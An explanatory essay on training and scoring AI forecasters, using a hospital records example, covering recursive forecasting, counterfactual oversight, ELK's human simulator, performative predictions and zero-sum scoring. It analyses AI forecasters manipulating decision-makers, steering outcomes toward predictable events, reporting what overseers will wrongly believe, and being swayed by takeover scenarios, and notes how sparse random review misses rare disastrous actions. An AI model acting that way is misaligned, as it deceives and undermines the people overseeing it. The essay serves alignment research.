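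Some errors enter only once. If the AI lacks information about the supplier, or is too optimistic only when it forecasts the event itself, the last forecast is off by 0.05 and the earlier ones repeat that error without adding to it. The bias compounds when each forecast adds its own distortion to the one it expects in the next forecast.

Training should reduce the bias, because a forecast that is regularly 0.05 above the next one loses reward. But the chain also divides the error into smaller pieces that are harder to detect. A first forecast that is 0.20 too high loses an extra 0.04 in reward when developers score it against the outcome. Four forecasts that are each 0.05 above the next lose an extra 0.0025 apiece, or 0.01 in total. If new information typically moves the forecast by 0.2 a month, developers need around 64 questions to be reasonably sure that a shift of 0.05 isn't chance. Corrections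 also have to start with the last forecast, because only the outcome in December can show that it was too high. The January forecast is rewarded in February, when nobody knows whether the February forecast was any good.

### What the scheme depends on

Without a real outcome at the end, the AI could say 90% every month and never be penalized, since each forecast would match the next. The final check therefore has to be one that the AI can't fake. In an example from Redwood Research, an AI forecasts which method of auditing AIs for hidden flaws will work best, and developers measure success on AIs they have deliberately given flaws. The forecasting AI then does best by naming the method that will catch those planted flaws, even if that method misses real ones. At the hospital, if the final check counted the wards that had logged in to the new system at least once, the AI would be rewarded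 for predicting that count, which covers less than the director cares about.

Developers also have to control the rewards until the chain ends. This matters most for forecasts about AI. If developers ask whether AIs will seize power, and the forecaster expects those AIs to control its rewards afterwards, its best answer is whatever those AIs would reward. Redwood Research suggests forecasting only events whose outcomes will be known well before any such takeover, or asking about early signs of one, such as safety controls starting to fail. A measurement taken just before the takeover would be too late, because the last forecaster in the chain would still be influenced by the rewards it expects after the takeover.

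The AI also has to believe that developers will do what they say. If it suspects that it is being tested and that developers will never use a February forecast to score its January one, it will go back to writing what looks good now. Developers would need a record of keeping such promises. They might not have to score every forecast, since Redwood Research thinks the method could work almost as well if the AI expected a reward only some of the time.

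The scheme also doesn't work on an AI that wants to please its user more than it wants reward. It becomes much less reliable if developers train a second AI to obtain favorable forecasts from the first, because the second AI would gain by tampering with whatever the forecasts measure. And it assumes that the forecast has little effect on the event, but people who act on a forecast can make it come true.

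### Has anyone tried it?

Redwood Research reports no experiments, so recursive forecasting is a proposal, and the closest evidence comes from training that shares one part of it.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues trained a model to forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, with more news available each time. This worked better than training on one date per event. The events were already over, so they could score every forecast against the eventual outcome rather than against the next forecast.

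Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used forecasts that did not come from the model itself as the training target. Levy first tested the principle on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded for coming close to the correct answer. Another was rewarded for coming close to a number that was randomly set to either 100 or 0, with the correct answer as the percentage chance of 100. If the answer was 60, for example, the target had a 60% chance of being 100. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75% of the time. The second was right about 65% of the time, no better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers.

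Levy then trained small models to match the prices of 512 heavily traded questions on Polymarket, a prediction market where a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. The forecasts of a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model. When Levy trained on real outcomes instead, the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

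The comparison is weaker evidence against training on outcomes than it appears, because the two sets of runs used different questions and different sources of information. In a note added in October 2026, Levy also regretted dividing rewards by their spread, and thought this had weakened the results of training on outcomes. Turtel and colleagues only subtracted the average reward, and their training on outcomes worked.

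According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), market prices are a less noisy training target than outcomes, but a model trained on them also learns the market's mistakes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market, and recommends training on both prices and outcomes. Recursive forecasting, which trains the January forecast toward the February one, partly addresses this problem because the February forecast draws on an extra month of news, though its mistakes can still carry over to the January forecast.

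Developers could test the scheme on past events, such as projects from 2024. An AI would forecast each project's result month by month, and developers would score each forecast against the next one and the final forecast against the result. They could then check whether the first forecasts become as accurate as those of an AI trained directly on the results. This would show whether the chain of forecasts can teach forecasting. To learn whether the scheme produces honest forecasts from an AI that pursues only the current month's reward, developers would first have to build such an AI.

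Even a successful test would cover only questions whose answers can eventually be observed. For a question of value, such as whether the new system was worth three slow weeks on every ward, the chain would need to end in a person's judgement, perhaps a decision the director makes in December.

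## Can forecasts be grounded in the principal's own decisions?

A hospital director decides whether a new records system was worth three slow weeks on every ward. Login records cannot answer that question, but the director's decision settles it for the hospital. An AI can forecast the decision, and developers can score the forecast once the director has decided.

To ground forecasts in the principal's own decisions, we first have to specify which decision we mean. The director, for example, could decide today after reading one memo, or in December after watching the system run for most of a year. They could also choose someone today whose later judgement they would trust, and leave the decision to that person. These decisions may differ, so an AI that predicts one of them well can be wrong about the others.

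### What the director would say if asked

Suppose the hospital goes ahead, and an AI transfers the old records. This involves 10,000 small decisions. For example, one file lists a patient as allergic to penicillin, and another records that the same patient took it last year without trouble. At six minutes per case, the director would need 1,000 hours to decide them all.

People usually discuss three ways of supervising an AI system: leaving it alone, telling it what to do each time, or watching it and stepping in when necessary. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano adds a fourth, in which the AI does whatever it predicts the person would have told it to do. Somebody actually asks the person only in a few randomly chosen cases, which is why the loop is called "counterfactual".

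With a 1% chance of review, the director reviews about 100 of the 10,000 cases, which takes ten hours. For each case, the AI might assign an 80% chance that the director would keep the allergy warning. If that case is selected for review, the prediction's Brier penalty is 0.04 if the director keeps the warning and 0.64 if they drop it. In Christiano's version, the AI acts on its prediction even in the cases under review, so it doesn't have to wait for the director's answer.

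The AI must not be able to foresee the draw, so that for every case it has to predict what the director would say if that case came up. Any useful predictor can make conditional predictions like this.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents the same idea, under the name *counterfactual oversight*, as a way of collecting training data. Developers usually label their data first and then release the system. If all the labels came from adult wards in January, they would be a poor guide to the children's ward in June, where doses depend on weight. A random draw that continues all year includes the children's ward in proportion to its share of the decisions. Because the draw comes after the AI has decided, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases that count for training and the rest. An AI that does well on the reviewed cases must therefore do well on the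 others too, at least on average. (*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that this is the design known as a counterfactual oracle, applied to imitating a person.)

Christiano expects most developers to manage with something less demanding than strict counterfactual oversight, but the strict version mattered to him for a theoretical reason. He had thought that training with human involvement could give a sophisticated AI useful information about its goals but couldn't define correct behaviour, and counterfactual oversight largely changed his mind.

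### What a 1% review misses

The guarantee concerns averages. Suppose that five of the 10,000 decisions are disastrous, such as deleting a real penicillin allergy. The chance that all five escape review is

$$0.99^5\approx 0.95.$$

The director would need to review about 45% of all the decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones. If 500 decisions were bad, the chance of missing them all would be under 1%. Random review is therefore good for detecting frequent mistakes but poor for detecting rare disastrous ones. Even if 100 reviews turned up no mistakes, the error rate could still be about 3%, or 300 bad decisions.

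The AI is also supposed to foresee the director's objections, which adds protection beyond review. Christiano's example is a system that buys any asset it expects to be worth more tomorrow. It could buy something that a court is about to freeze, or that the system's owner would find unethical. An AI that predicts its owner's reactions can avoid such purchases even if nobody has ever labelled one. Similarly, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them without seeing examples of dropped boxes.

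This could make reviews very rare. Christiano suggests a probability of 0.001% for the draw. At that rate, the hospital's 10,000 decisions would probably produce no reviews. Some reviews are still needed, for two reasons. People who are never consulted forget how to do the job, although one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from thousands of machines. A weak predictor also needs regular examples of what the person says.

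When reviews are rare, the director can spend a day on each one or put it to a committee. Christiano even imagines putting decisions to a democracy. The AI then predicts a more careful judgement than the director could give on the spot. To test this, developers can record the circumstances of some urgent decisions, then compare both the AI's prediction and a nurse's quick decision with a committee's conclusion after long thought. If the AI comes closer to the committee than the nurse does, the case for leaving the decision to the nurse is much weaker.

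In *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, Christiano presents the approach as a middle ground between human control of every decision and no human control. Controlling every decision becomes more limiting and expensive as AI improves. With a strong predictor, any failure is either a prediction error or a mistake the director would also have made. The Arbital article concedes that this approach, like all oversight, needs the AI's cooperation. An AI that wanted to exclude people would have many opportunities to do so.

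Developers also have to ask the AI for a prediction, not its own opinion. In *Judge AI* (2026), researchers gave GPT the materials of a court case and asked it to decide the appeal as a judge, then asked it to predict how 25 US judges would vote. The predicted judges upheld the lower court less often than GPT did when it decided alone. The researchers suggest that GPT had learned that judges on a panel influence one another. Similarly, a hospital may get a different answer if it asks for "the management board's decision" rather than "the director's decision".

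### What the director will decide in December

The director's answer today can't reflect evidence that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the supplier's contract lets the hospital withdraw in December. In January, the AI gives an 80% chance that the director will keep the new system. The AI's penalty is 0.04 if the director keeps it and 0.64 if the director withdraws.

To arrive at 80%, the AI has to predict both what will happen and what the director will make of it. It might think that there is a 75% chance of a large fall in medication errors. If errors do fall, it expects the director to keep the system with a probability of 95%, and otherwise with a probability of 35%:

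$$0.75\times0.95+0.25\times0.35=0.80.$$

If the director withdraws, developers can't tell from the score alone whether the AI overestimated the software or the director's patience. They can find out by asking the AI for separate forecasts of the number of errors and of how the director would respond to that number, since the hospital will know by December how many errors there were. The director can also use these forecasts. If the AI predicts in January that the director would probably withdraw even after a large fall in errors, the director might look for a less disruptive plan.

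Rating the AI's advice in hindsight would give the AI more reward when the director is pleased. With forecasts, correctly predicting that the director will withdraw scores as well as correctly predicting that they will keep the system, so the AI's reward doesn't depend on their satisfaction. The AI could still increase its reward by making the director more predictable.

Waiting for the director's decision takes as long as waiting for any other December outcome. Redwood Research's recursive forecasting could shorten the wait, with the director's decision as the final check. The AI would make the monthly forecasts itself, and only the last step would include any new judgement by the director.

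Two proposals from 2026 also give weight to later judgements. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would require an AI to produce courses of events that people still endorse afterwards, which it calls *reflective endorsement*. If $\tau$ is what happened and $\theta_T$ stands for the person's preferences at the end, the requirement is roughly

$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau,\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

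Regret is high if the person, looking back, would prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. The amount of regret developers will tolerate is $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$. If the director says in December that introducing the system one ward at a time would have been clearly better, the project may fail the test even though it did more good than harm.

Somebody has to choose when "the end" is. A director who decides in the worst week of a winter flu outbreak may withdraw from a system they would have kept in March. *Constructive Alignment* uses a single fixed date for simplicity, mentions judging over a longer period as an alternative, and acknowledges that such choices are value judgements.

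*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people twice, once when they use an AI's answer and again after they have seen the results. The person's second answer reflects changed preferences as well as new information, since the researchers found that people refine their preferences, and sometimes rebuild them, as they live with the consequences.

A written record from January would help separate the two kinds of change. Suppose the director writes that they would accept three slow weeks per ward in return for 40 fewer harmful errors a year. If exactly that happens and the director still withdraws in December, they haven't changed their mind about the facts. Either they now want something different, or they never understood what three slow weeks would be like. Those explanations support different conclusions about which answer the AI should aim for, and the record wouldn't show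 which is right.

### When the later decision is worse

More time doesn't guarantee a better decision, and the AI's own advice may make it worse. Suppose the director thinks the two options are equally likely to be right, and choosing wrongly would cost £1 million. A £200,000 trial would show for certain which is right. If the AI gives no advice, choosing without the trial would cost £500,000 on average, so the director pays for the trial and always chooses correctly.

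Now suppose an AI gives advice that is right 85% of the time. Following it without a trial costs £150,000 on average, less than the trial, so the director sensibly skips the trial and chooses wrongly 15% of the time. The hospital saves money on average, but the director's decision becomes a less reliable standard for scoring anything, because it matches whatever the AI advised.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses this effect with a model of people who weigh the cost of information against its benefits. Making advice more informative or easier to understand doesn't always help. More informative advice can discourage people from gathering valuable evidence before the advice is good enough to replace that evidence. The harm is easy to produce in the hospital example because the trial is all or nothing. In the model, for a standard family of information costs, advice can't make decisions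 worse on average if the world has only two possible states.

A developer who wants to use the December decision as a check therefore has to protect the evidence behind it. The hospital could commit to the trial in January, whatever the AI advises.

The director might also leave in June. Developers should say in advance whether the AI is forecasting this director's decision or the decision of whoever holds the post. If there is a 10% chance of a successor, who is as likely to withdraw as not, the 80% forecast for this director becomes $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.5=0.77$ for whoever holds the post. The difference is small here, but a forecast over twenty years would be almost entirely about people the director has never met.

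### Letting each self choose the next

Some questions take more than a year to answer. Whether the hospital should let AI run its intensive care in 2050 may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. The director can't judge this now and has no particular reason to trust whoever is in charge in 2050.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, suggest crossing this distance in small steps. Their section on *indirect normativity* defines what an AI should aim for through a sequence of people, without saying what is good. The person today judges only the next 24 hours and doesn't try to work out the consequences for 2050. If the AI is considering whether to lock the front door, it predicts what the person will be like tomorrow if it does and if it doesn't. Today's person then chooses which of these two future versions they would rather leave their decisions to. If one has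 missed a meal and the other has eaten, they would probably pick the one who has eaten.

Call the chosen person $H_1$. The AI then predicts whom $H_1$ would choose, which gives $H_2$, and so on:

$$H_{t+1}=\arg\max_{h}\;T_{H_t}(h).$$

$T_{H_t}(h)$ is how much $H_t$ would trust person $h$. After many steps, the AI picks the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best. The AI predicts the whole chain before it acts, so nobody has to wait until 2050. In a fuller version, each person would also say how much they like what is happening in the world, so that views about the long run form gradually.

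In an example from Christiano, an evaluator who looks at a predicted person in 2030 may be unable to tell whether things are going well for that person. The evaluator can leave that judgement to a person in 2029, who knows far more about the circumstances. The evaluator trusts the person in 2029 because a person in 2028 has already judged that things are going well in 2029.

The next person in the chain is normally a slightly later version of the current one, since people tend to trust those much like themselves. But anyone may instead choose somebody wiser, a successor if they expect to die, or even a machine. A company or a neighbourhood could take the place of the individual. The people in the chain could also have two AIs debate which successor deserves their trust.

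Christiano and colleagues argue that an AI hardly needs to predict what people will think after decades of change, a task that seems hopeless. It has to keep people safe, gain money and influence they can later use for almost anything, and do what they want once they have worked out what that is. An AI seeking power for itself would also have to plan for a long series of future copies, each using what the last one gained. If that AI can plan so far ahead, Christiano and colleagues hope an equally capable AI can do so for people.

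That hope depends on several assumptions. Keeping people safe and reasonably happy has to be fairly easy, even while the AI competes for resources. People have to be content with an AI that handles only the basics while they make up their minds. Both the people and the AI have to be able to follow reasoning about as complicated as the proposal itself.

One reader asked whether the chain might lead to someone in a very improbable world. An AI could gain power while understanding only probable futures, so it might be unable to predict such a person. Christiano answered that he wants everyone in the chain to resemble the people who will really exist, ideally so closely that nobody could tell them apart. He worries about very unusual people because they are hard to predict and may behave strangely.

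The same reader wondered how anybody could get advice for today from a person decades away who is busy with their own life. Christiano's preferred answer is to ask that person only what they want their own future to look like. They would more or less be giving instructions to their own AI, and wouldn't have to study a world they had never seen.

### Does a long chain improve judgement?

Small mistakes could lead the chain to a terrible outcome. If each day carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of trusting the wrong successor, and that mistake could not be undone, the chance of making it within thirty years would be about 67%.

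Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as unavoidable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and any hope that they will eventually reach good conclusions depends on a series of such choices. Christiano and colleagues see little hope of a solution elsewhere if future people can't work out what to do, even with many generations to learn and any tools they choose to build.

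The comparison supports the claim that the chain is no worse than ordinary life, but it leaves out the time ordinary life gives people to notice their mistakes. An AI that acts today on the predicted end of the chain takes away some of that time, unless its actions keep people's options open.

In a 2019 variant of iterated amplification, predictions of a user's own future work can help the user get further. The AI receives no reward, and its only actions are predictions of what comes next, which the user reads. If the director is writing a plan for the hospital, the AI shows them the plan as it would probably stand after $n$ more steps of work, and the director continues from there. In the next round, the AI predicts $n$ steps of work by a director who already has this help, so the director gets further still.

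The proposal assumes that a user who gets no predictions does at least tolerably well. It also assumes that if the AI accurately predicts the next $n$ steps of a way of working worth $u$, a user who reads those predictions achieves at least $F(u,n)$. These assumptions imply an improvement only if $F(u,n)>u$, which is supposed to hold when $u$ is high enough and fail when $u$ is low.

Take the invented rule $F(u,n)=1.5u-2$ for some fixed $n$, which gives an improvement whenever $u$ is above 4.

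| | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent director | 5 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 7.4 |
| Confused director | 3 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.6 |

These are guaranteed minimums, so the confused director might still do better. But predicting what they would write next week may only bring them to the same confusion sooner. Developers would have to find out whether a real director is above the threshold, and the proposal doesn't include a method for doing so.

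The predictions also have to be very accurate. Suppose results range from 0 to 100, and the AI's predictions put 5% of their probability in the wrong place. Without further assumptions about what the user values, this could lower the expected result by as much as 5 points. Counting errors this way is harsh because it treats a slightly reworded plan as a completely different one. One suggested remedy is to measure how much two texts differ in meaning, perhaps by studying how people rewrite a text without changing what it says. A harmless change of wording would then barely count as an error.

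### When someone has influenced the later self

A person who compares their possible selves a day ahead can see whether those selves are safe and fed, but not necessarily whether someone has talked one of them into a bad idea. If one of those selves saw the advertisement that leaves people obsessed with paperclips, a chain of later selves would pass the obsession on.

Christiano and colleagues rely on manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it, and don't try to make the AI recognise it. Suppose a supplier's AI can choose among 1,000 sales presentations, and in January the director sees no reason to prefer one to another. After 999 of them, the director would reject a ten-year contract and rate it −10. The supplier's AI picks the remaining one, after which the director would sign enthusiastically and rate the contract +10.

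If the hospital's AI is scored only against the director who saw that presentation, signing counts as a success. Averaging over all the versions of the director who looked equally trustworthy in January gives

$$\frac{999\times(-10)+10}{1000}=-9.98.$$

The contract now counts as a failure, and nobody had to understand how the presentation worked. But the calculation requires the AI to predict how the director would have reacted to presentations they never saw, including ones that only another AI considered. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether AIs can answer such questions, and think the problem might remain open even if the rest of the proposal works.

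Averaging can also favour the wrong majority. If people could breathe many mixtures of gases without immediate trouble, but slowly went mad in all except ordinary air, madness would be the normal result across the mixtures. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to circumstances like those that people are adapted to. They warn against giving extra weight to whatever would have happened if no one had asked, because an adversary may already have arranged that.

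The hospital's own AI might also manipulate people, since making the director easy to please by December could be simpler than running a good project. The proposed defence is *decoupling*, which means having someone from a different future judge each future. A director from one predicted December would judge what happened in another, with the AI answering their questions about it. The AI then couldn't raise its score by making the director in the second future easier to please. Christiano has since agreed that merely asking future people how good things are brings the manipulation problem back, and that decoupling has to solve it. The drawback is that a judge from another future may want different things from the people who live in the one they are judging.

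### When later selves have lost control, or don't want to say so

Even if the later selves are sensible and haven't been manipulated, they can fail as a check because they are no longer in charge. For instance, their AI may have failed to gain enough influence while other AIs took over the economy. People might not notice until they asked for something and their AI couldn't provide it.

By then it would be too late to change course, so the AI must account for the failure beforehand. If it predicts that people at the end of a plan will ask for things it can't deliver, it should count this against the plan now and consider another. Christiano and colleagues expect almost anyone to be unhappy about having lost power, so the AI can do this without knowing what people will ask for. The people in the predicted future only have to say what they want, and don't need to know that the AI is comparing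 their world with others.

Some of the people making these future judgements, though, will work out that what they say affects what today's AI does. Suppose a person in 2035 realises that their AI made a serious mistake in 2027. If they say so, today's AI will avoid the mistake and bring about a different future in which that person never exists, so they have a strong reason to say that everything is fine.

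Christiano doesn't have a clear answer to this. He thinks the problem is worse for many other ways of defining values through people's judgements, including other forms of decoupling. Judges in these schemes may rate their own world above the rest. If people always favour their own future, their complaints no longer give the AI a reason to gain influence on their behalf. He doubts that developers could restore that reason without giving up the decoupling that protects people from manipulation.

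A milder version of this problem could arise at the hospital in December. A director who staked their reputation on the new system may keep it to avoid admitting a mistake, and an AI could correctly predict this. The hospital could give the final decision to a committee with no stake in the project. The AI would then forecast the committee's judgement, and the committee may weigh the nurses' three slow weeks differently than the director would.

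### What the director will conclude and what is true

Even an unmanipulated director with no reputation to protect may believe something false. Christiano and colleagues' report is mainly about this problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show, so that people can choose the plan whose video looks best. Putting a picture in front of the camera would then work as well as disabling the alarm did in Christiano's earlier example. But to predict the video, the AI must have worked out that the video would be false.

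The obvious remedy is to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using simple cases where people can supply the correct answers. This training could produce either of two kinds of AI. One translates its own information about the room into terms that people understand. The other, which the researchers call the *human simulator*, predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers whenever people are right, so both fit correct training data equally well. If people get even one training case wrong, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

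An AI that forecasts the principal's decisions is a human simulator by design. If the director is going to make a mistake, the AI earns the best score by predicting that mistake. This holds whether the decision comes from a random draw, from December or from the end of a long chain.

Suppose the AI expects, with 95% probability, that the director will conclude in December that every allergy record transferred correctly. It also thinks that there is only a 60% chance that they did. Both figures can be perfectly calibrated. Together they imply at least a 35% chance that the director will be satisfied while some records are missing:

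$$0.95-0.60=0.35.$$

A developer who asks only about the director's conclusion will never see the second figure. Waiting longer helps only if someone discovers the missing records, and a missing allergy record may go unnoticed until a doctor prescribes the wrong drug.

Each step of the chain depends on the same distinction between being well and looking well on camera. A person who compares two predicted selves has to know that both are as well as they look. For this purpose, Christiano and colleagues explicitly assume that an AI will answer such questions truthfully. Their report presents how to train such an AI as an open problem.

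The hospital can avoid part of the difficulty if staff compare a random sample of the new records with the old ones and give the director the results before the director decides.

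## What happens when a forecast changes the decision it informs?

A director who reads a forecast in January may act on it and change the outcome that developers use to score it in December. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast has no such effect. The expected Brier penalty for reporting $q$ when the true chance is $p$ is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$. The second term is the penalty due to chance, and it is smallest when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. If the report can change $p$, the AI can lower its expected penalty by choosing a report that makes the event more predictable.

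### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose the director publishes the AI's forecast that every ward will be using the new records system by December. Ward managers train their staff early if they expect the project to succeed, and put it off if they don't, so the true chance is $p=0.3+0.6q$. An honest forecast has to be right after people have read it, and here only 75% is, because $0.3+0.6\times0.75=0.75$. The expected penalty works out as

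$$(q-p)^2+p(1-p)=0.3-0.2q^2.$$

The honest forecast has an expected penalty of about 0.19, while a forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.10. The AI therefore scores best by forecasting 100%, which makes the true chance of success 90%. The director may not mind that. But in a hospital with less committed managers, where $p=0.1+0.6q$, the honest forecast is 25% and the AI scores best by forecasting 0%, which cuts the chance of success to 10%.

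In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after it is made. They prove that if the true chance of an event is a randomly drawn, smooth function of the forecast, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never both a fixed point and the best-scoring answer. Even if raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true chance by only two, the best-scoring forecast under the Brier score can be ten points away from the resulting true chance.

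In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The 10% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.09. Forecasting a run with certainty makes a run about 95% likely and lowers the expected penalty to 0.054, so the AI gets its best score by causing a run.

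Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as developers like. But such a rule penalizes errors very unevenly, and might penalize an error near 67% vastly more than the same error near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth.

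The result also depends on how developers train the AI. They can collect the outcomes that followed its old forecasts, train it to match those outcomes, and repeat. In the first hospital, a forecast of 50% leads to success 60% of the time, a forecast of 60% leads to 66%, and so on towards 75%. This training doesn't reward the AI for changing the outcome, so its forecasts end up honest. For the bank, though, training that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and training that starts above 60% ends at 90%, so what happens to the bank depends on an arbitrary starting point. An AI could still learn to steer outcomes if it searches for the forecast with the best expected score, or if developers keep whichever models scored best after release.

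### Forecasts about options that nobody tries

Sometimes no forecast can match the risk that results from it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a forecast risk of death above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast above 70% therefore lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 70% or lower leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, so these patients get no extra care.

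The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment. A forecast of what would happen if the doctors gave extra care stays accurate whatever they decide. But developers can score only the forecast for the treatment that the patient receives.

The hospital's director faces the same difficulty. Suppose the aim is to cut harmful medication errors by a quarter. The true chance of success is 60% if the director replaces the records system and 10% if the director keeps it.

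| The AI's forecast for replacing | Its forecast for keeping | The director's choice | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 10% (honest) | Replace | 0.24 |
| 5% (false) | 10% (honest) | Keep | 0.09 |

The forecast is still false, but it goes unpunished because nobody replaces the system and finds out. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the director always takes the option that looks best.

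The director could choose at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that getting honest forecasts for every option requires the decision maker to give each one some chance of being chosen. Suppose the director goes against the forecasts 5% of the time, and developers multiply the penalty by 20 when that happens. The rarely chosen option then counts in full on average, so a forecast of 5% for replacing raises the AI's average penalty by $(0.05-0.6)^2$, or about 0.30. But the director would have to be willing to make what looks like the wrong choice for the whole hospital one time in twenty. Making that rarer requires larger multipliers and more training data.

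### Giving the forecaster a share in the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a director who doesn't want to gamble. The AI recommends an option and forecasts its results, and the director follows the recommendation. A *decision scoring rule* then sets the AI's reward from the forecast and the actual result. The rule is proper if the AI can do no better than to recommend the option that is best for the director and forecast its results honestly.

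They prove that such a rule can give the AI a positive reason to be honest about only one feature of the recommended option's results, which is their expected value to the director. Suppose replacing the system could lose £4 million, gain £1 million or gain £6 million. The AI believes that the middle result has a 90% chance and the others 5% each. It could instead report 10% for the middle result and 45% for each of the others. Both forecasts imply an average gain of £1 million, so a proper rule must give them the same expected score, although the second describes a far riskier project. In general, the rule can't strictly reward honesty about how widely the results might vary or how likely a particular result is. (The proof leaves aside some extreme cases, such as a project certain to have the best possible result. The rule can also reward forecasts of evidence that the director will see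 before acting, since the recommendation doesn't affect that evidence.)

This is because any further reward for accuracy would make predictable options more attractive. Under the Brier score, for example, an AI gets a perfect score if it recommends a plan that is certain to fail and says that it is certain to fail. The restriction matters less when only two results are possible, because the expected value then determines the probability of each.

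The simplest proper rule gives the AI a fixed share of whatever the project turns out to be worth. To learn how much the AI expects the project to be worth, the director can sell it shares at a rising price, and it will buy until the price reaches that value. One version gives an AI that claims a value of $m$, for a project that turns out to be worth $y$, a reward of

$$my-\tfrac{1}{2}m^2.$$

If the AI expects the best plan to be worth 3, it earns 4.5 on average by forecasting 3, but only 4 if it forecasts 2 or 4. Recommending a plan worth 2 would earn it at most 2. With several forecasters, none can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, so the director can't let them bet against it.

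Shares lead the AI to recommend the best plan because they give it a stake in the result. But if the director judges in December what the result is worth, the AI gains by swaying that judgement, just as it does with hindsight ratings.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson removes the stake by using two forecasters. Both forecast the result of every option, the director chooses one, and each AI's reward is the other's penalty minus its own. If their forecasts for the chosen option are $q_1$ and $q_2$, the first AI's expected reward under the Brier score is

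$$\left[(q_2-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]-\left[(q_1-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]=(q_2-p)^2-(q_1-p)^2.$$

A predictable option lowers both AIs' penalties equally, and the reductions cancel out, so neither AI gains by steering the director towards it. Once the director has chosen, the first AI can't change $q_2$, and its best forecast is the true probability.

The scheme must also prevent the two AIs from settling on the same lie. Hudson's director judges each option by the more favourable of its two forecasts. Suppose both AIs give replacing a 5% chance, so the director keeps the old system. If either AI switched to the honest 60%, the director would replace the system and that AI would score $(0.05-0.6)^2$, or about 0.30. Suppose instead that both AIs give keeping the old system a 90% chance. If either switched to the honest 10%, the director would still go by the other AI's 90% and keep the system, and the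 honest AI would score 0.64. In equilibrium, where neither AI can gain by changing its own forecasts, both are honest about the best option and the director chooses it. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring rules of this kind can achieve this without treating some outcomes as better than others.

The AIs have less reason to be honest about rejected options. Both could make a rejected option look worse than it is, though they can't make it look better than the best option. The director could force honesty about every option by always choosing one the AIs disagree about. This would work only if both AIs knew the exact probabilities, since the slightest noise in their forecasts would make the choice practically random.

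The main theorem also assumes that both AIs know the true probabilities. Suppose keeping the old system has a 55% chance of reducing errors enough, but only the first AI knows this, and the second reports 10%. Both know that replacing the system has a 60% chance. If the first AI reports 61% for keeping, the director keeps the old system, and the first AI earns $(0.10-0.55)^2-(0.61-0.55)^2$, or about 0.20. If the first AI had been honest, the director would have replaced the system and the AI would have earned nothing. The first AI gains by steering the director to a slightly worse option because it knows more about that option than the second AI does.

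Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A random neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose actions with better predicted outcomes. Hudson deliberately let the forecaster learn from its effect on the choice during training. With ordinary scoring, the forecaster became most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, because it had learned to steer the choice towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving.

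With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. In one version, the model competed against an identical copy. The other version randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts. When Hudson started from a model that had already learned to steer decisions, the second version removed the steering faster and more fully than taking away the incentive did. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the decision maker chooses the disputed action. This is encouraging for cases where forecasters' knowledge differs slightly, but both forecasts came from the same network, so neither drew on information that the other lacked.

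### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI that is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. On a few random occasions, a machine hides the answer from everyone and scores it once the outcome is known. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the AI gets zero reward. The AI therefore does best by giving the answer that would be right if nobody read it, and it earns nothing by trying to influence readers.

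In a small experiment, a neural network was trained to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network learned to forecast 6. Once that forecast was published, the company earned $0.7\times6+0.6\times6=7.8$. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct once published. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

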